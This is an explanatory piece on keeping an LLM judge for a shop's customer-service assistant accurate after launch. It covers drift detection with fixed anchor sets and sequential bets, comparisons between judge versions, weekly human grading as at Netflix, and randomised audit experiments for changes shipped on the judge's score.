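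The shop's rule forbids a release when any measure gets significantly worse. The shop makes an exception and records the reason, which is that going back to the old version would cost about $252,000 a week in improper refunds, at $40 each. Experts then read 100 of the unresolved late requests and find that 60 of the customers were asking how to get a repair, which the refusal had not explained. The shop adds instructions and a shipping label, chooses resolution within policy as the main outcome, and then tests the new wording.

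If the loss had come from parcel-tracking requests, the shop should have kept the old version, even if the judge and the experts both preferred the new replies. A refund rule would not explain why those customers wrote back, and an unresolved tracking request is a real failure.

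## Keeping the judge checked after launch

Suppose the share of live replies that the shop's judge passes falls from 76% to 66% in a week. If the judge still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the share of good replies has dropped from 80% to about 66%, and the shop has a serious problem. But the company that supplies the judge model may have updated it. If the updated judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it would pass 66% of live replies even if 80% were still good.

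### What can change

Drift is a change over time that makes an earlier check out of date. It can affect the judge, the assistant, the customers or the experts' standards, and each leaves a different pattern in the data:

| What changed | Judge's verdicts on old graded replies | Judge's score for new replies to stored requests | Live score | Experts' grades when they regrade old replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
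| The judge's model or prompt | Change | Changes | Changes | Same |
| The assistant | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| The customers and their requests | Same | Same | Usually changes | Same |
| The experts' standards | Same | Same | Same | Change |

The shop puts the same stored requests to the current assistant each time. DoorDash tests its ordering assistant in a similar way, as Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) explain in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*. A typical full test runs 50 scripted scenarios eight times each. A language model plays the customer, and recorded data replace live stock and order histories. The scenarios stay the same, so a change in customers can't explain a lower score.

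The live score can also stay level while the judge gets worse, and only new human grades would reveal this. For example, if the shop starts selling subscriptions, the judge may pass wrong answers about cancelling them as often as it passes right answers about parcels.

A new version of a judge model can grade very differently from the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. The average score moved in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Two of the newer models were more lenient and three were stricter. Upgrades also don't reliably make judges more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested steps between neighbouring models in two families and found a robust gain in only one.

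The shop can reduce the risk of a silent change by requesting a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one. But that version may not stay available. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became inaccessible partway through the study.

### The anchor-set method

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set of outputs that people have graded, and keeps the outputs and grades fixed. While the judge scores live traffic, it also rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors stay the same, a change in their scores means the judge has changed. If only the live scores change, the cause should be the product or its traffic.

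The shop could use the 200 replies from its final test as anchors. The experts passed 120 of them and the judge passed 124. Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the shop calculates

g = (judge's verdict − experts' verdict + 1) / 2

with a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. So g is 0 when the judge wrongly fails a reply, 0.5 when it agrees with the experts, and 1 when it wrongly passes a reply. At launch, the average was 0.51.

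The shop then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each anchor by

1 + λ × (0.51 − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. Li's method sets λ from earlier results, but this example keeps it at 1. The table shows a typical 100 scorings for the original judge and for the stricter one, with its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90.

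| Result for one anchor | Multiply the stake by | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly fails the reply | 1.51 | 6 times | 12 times |
| Judge agrees with the experts | 1.01 | 86 times | 84 times |
| Judge wrongly passes the reply | 0.51 | 8 times | 4 times |
| **Stake after 100 scorings** | | **0.13** | **22** |

The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20. With 20 anchors a day, the shop would typically detect the stricter judge in about five days.

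With an unchanged judge, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.06 × 1.51 + 0.86 × 1.01 + 0.08 × 0.51), so the bet is fair. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This limit holds however long the betting continues, so the shop can check the stake after every anchor. Adding a second series of bets that the judge has become more lenient brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

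An ordinary significance test does not protect against false alarms when a team keeps repeating it. Li ran one continuously on anchor scores from chatbot answers, and it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

The guarantee depends on an accurate starting average. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the shop should score every anchor several times at launch. Otherwise a small chance error in the average could slowly build up into a false alarm.

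### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries that people had already rated. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change began after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items, while a separate monitor checked for drops in the live scores. If the anchor alarm came first, or followed the live alarm within 300 items, the method attributed the alarm to a change in the judge.

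| What Li changed | Runs that blamed the judge: chatbot answers | Runs that blamed the judge: summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Judge model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge prompt, to a stricter one | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter prompt better tests whether the method identifies the right cause, because a more lenient judge raises the live scores and couldn't have triggered a monitor that detects only falls. Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real product fault.

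The method needs enough anchors and has to rescore them often. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, it detected the more lenient model in only 7% of runs. In a separate test on chatbot answers, Li artificially made the judge much harsher and used a shorter waiting period of 50 items. The smaller set-up then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the live monitor raised its alarm long before the anchor scores revealed the change in the judge.

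Even with plenty of anchors, the method can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly passes 32 of the 200 anchors instead of 16, and wrongly fails 28 instead of 12. Its specificity falls to 60% and its sensitivity to about 77%, but the average of g is still 0.51. The shop can fix this by running one bet on the replies the experts passed and another on the replies they failed.

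Li acknowledges other limits. The method is less likely to detect a change that affects only one topic, such as warranty questions. If the judge and the product change together, the method flags only the judge, so the shop must check the assistant again after dealing with the judge. The human grades can also go out of date, so the shop should store each anchor with the refund policy that applied at the time, and regrade the anchors if its experts change their standards.

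A fault in the judge's live input could also mislead the shop. If order records stop reaching the judge, its live verdicts will change, but its verdicts on the anchors will look normal because the anchors have their own stored records. The shop would then blame the assistant. Xu and colleagues report that a meaningful share of the failures flagged at DoorDash are faults in the evaluation system, usually because the judge wrongly gave a fail or the recorded conversation had gaps.

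### Replacing the judge on purpose

Before the shop changes its judge model, it can compare the old and new versions. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. A pass or fail carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If the two versions disagree on 14% of replies, the shop would need about 110 anchors to detect a ten-percentage-point fall in the pass rate with 80% power.

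A comparison of averages can miss a much worse problem. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 model calls on fixed anchors, with a different response to each result:

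- If the new judge no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, don't use it.
- If it ranks the outputs differently, rescore the old outputs with it or keep the old judge.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient, adjust its scores.

One of their warning signs is a single score that accounts for more than half the results. Almost any pass-or-fail judge would trigger it, so the shop should compare sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J instead.

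Anchors can also make a shift look larger or smaller than it is. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. The shop should therefore also try both judges on recent replies.

### Netflix's weekly check

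Anchors can't show whether the judge handles new kinds of output correctly. To check these, Kong and colleagues at Netflix have people grade about 300 recommendation explanations each week during online tests. The team divides the sample by whether the judge passed the explanation at once, passed it after a revision, or rejected it for good. They also include extra explanations for newer titles, where they expect problems to appear first.

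At least three raters grade each explanation, and the majority grade counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority. For every measure, such as specificity, it requires

judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

A lower score raises an alert. Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and again to newly added titles. The table works out the minimum specificity for two invented weeks at the shop:

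| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 96% | 92% | 88% | 92% | 4 points | 84% |
| Week 2 | 95% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 65% |

A judge with a specificity of 80% would trigger an alert in the first week but not in the second. Kong and colleagues intend the limit to move so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. But the raters may also disagree because they were careless or the guidelines were vague. In the second week, the judge could miss a third of bad replies without triggering an alert.

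Three raters are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. If raters' scores typically vary by 4 points around an average of 92%, chance alone could put the minimum anywhere from about 77% to 91%. The shop should add a fixed minimum and a separate alert for falling agreement among raters.

The rule is strict in one respect, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. If three raters and the judge all chose between two grades at random, each rater would match the majority 75% of the time and the judge would match it only 50% of the time.

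No alert went off during Netflix's five-week test. An alert is supposed to start automatic retuning of the judge, and then a manual review before the new version goes live, but this process has never run online. Kong and colleagues don't report how wide the acceptance band was, so the lack of alerts is only modest evidence that the judge stayed accurate.

They also suggest that a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass points to a problem with the model writing the explanations, not the judge. But a stricter judge would cause the same fall, so Netflix would need anchors to tell which one had changed.

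At two minutes a grade, the same routine would take the shop 30 hours a week. The shop could use a smaller weekly sample or grade 300 replies once a month, but would then take longer to notice a problem.

### Why the shop needs two golden sets

Netflix adds each weekly sample to its tuning set, which began with its original benchmark. This keeps the set current as new titles appear, but makes accuracy on it a poor way to detect a change in the judge. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the old examples and 80% of the new ones. If the team adds as many new examples as there were old ones, measured accuracy falls from 90% to 85% even though the judge hasn't changed.

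The shop therefore needs a fixed set of examples for detecting changes in the judge and a growing set that represents current traffic. Tuning the judge on either set would make that set unreliable as a test, so the shop should never tune on the fixed set and should test the judge on new examples before adding them to the tuning pool.

Tuning a judge on recent examples can also make it less accurate when the data next changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, ran simulations in which a program repeatedly retuned judges as the judges scored online-shopping conversations. Partway through, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly. In one set-up, the retuned judge's error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the change, 12% higher straight after it, and 25% lower by the end, after more retuning.

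The untuned prompt's error in these runs seems to have fallen after the change, so the retuned judge's trouble probably came from fitting the earlier conversations too closely. Kleinkop and colleagues find this explanation plausible but say their experiment doesn't prove it.

They also compared retuning on a schedule with retuning whenever recent errors passed a limit. Retuning based on errors matched or beat the schedule in seven of eight settings. However, the simulation supplied a human score for every conversation immediately. The shop has human grades for only a few replies, and they arrive late, so retuning based on errors would respond more slowly there.

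### When the judge decides what ships

Checking the judge against human grades can't show whether better scores still lead to better user outcomes. If the shop uses the ship, drop or test rule, it stops measuring outcomes for changes it ships or drops on the judge's score alone. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests alone can't rule out a failure among the shipped changes.

Suppose the team learns to raise the judge's scores by prompting the assistant to restate the policy in every reply. Customers find the replies tedious, and more of them ask for a person. The changes with the largest score gains are now the most likely to do harm, and they are also the ones that skip the A/B test.

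Schultzberg simulated a similar failure in a company that considers 150 changes in each period. After the seventh period, changes that raised the judge's score by a very large amount began to harm users. The company shipped about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them failed to help, though it had accepted a rate of only 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulation runs.

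The remedy is to choose some of these changes at random and run an A/B test on each as it ships, keeping a small share of users on the old version. Schultzberg calls these tests audit experiments. The choice has to be random because auditing only the changes a team doubts would give results that don't represent the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of the changes it shipped, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. By then it would have audited about 27 changes.

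The right audit rate depends on how many changes a company ships this way and how quickly it needs to detect a failure. A company that ships two a month would need more than a year to collect 27 results, even if it audited every change. A company that ships 100 a month could audit one in ten and have 27 results within three months.

The more precise each audit is, the fewer audits the shop needs to notice a problem. In Schultzberg's main example, shipped changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average. If the true gain fell to 0.10 points, the shop would need about 11 audits to notice if each had a standard error of 0.3 points, and about 42 if each had a standard error of 0.7 points. Keeping only 10% of customers on the old version limits the delay to the release, but it requires nearly three times as many customers as an even split for the same precision.

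Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open. A sensible approach is to audit every change at first and reduce the rate only after enough results match the predictions. The shop should also test some changes the rule would drop, or it won't notice if the judge starts rejecting good ones.

### When to check again

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of examples at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings (which control how a model chooses its words) change. DoorDash also collects fresh human grades when it revises its criteria or adds features to its assistant.

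The judge also needs checking when the assistant switches to a new model. When DoorDash replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge's scores dropped sharply. The team found real faults, such as search requests in the wrong format, and fixed them until the scores recovered. Xu and colleagues don't mention human grades for the new model's conversations. The shop would need those grades, as it does for any new version.

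For the shop, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings are about to change | Score the anchors and a sample of recent graded replies with both versions. Start a new baseline after switching. |
| The provider announces that it will withdraw the judge model | Test a replacement while the old model is still available. |
| The assistant gets a new model or a major new prompt | Have experts grade a random sample of its replies and measure the judge's error rates again. |
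| The shop adds a product, policy or group of customers | Grade replies to the new requests and report the judge's results on them separately. |
| The experts revise their criteria | Regrade the affected anchors and start a new baseline. |
| The anchor alarm goes off | Stop using the judge's scores for decisions until experts have checked its recent verdicts. |
| Live scores move but anchor scores don't | Check the judge's input, then run the stored requests, then look for changes in the traffic. |
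| A change ships on the judge's score alone | Include it in the random draw for an audit experiment. |
| Every week, or every month if experts are short of time | Have at least three people grade a fresh sample of live replies. |
| Every quarter | Rescore all the anchors, and have experts regrade some old replies without seeing their earlier grades. |
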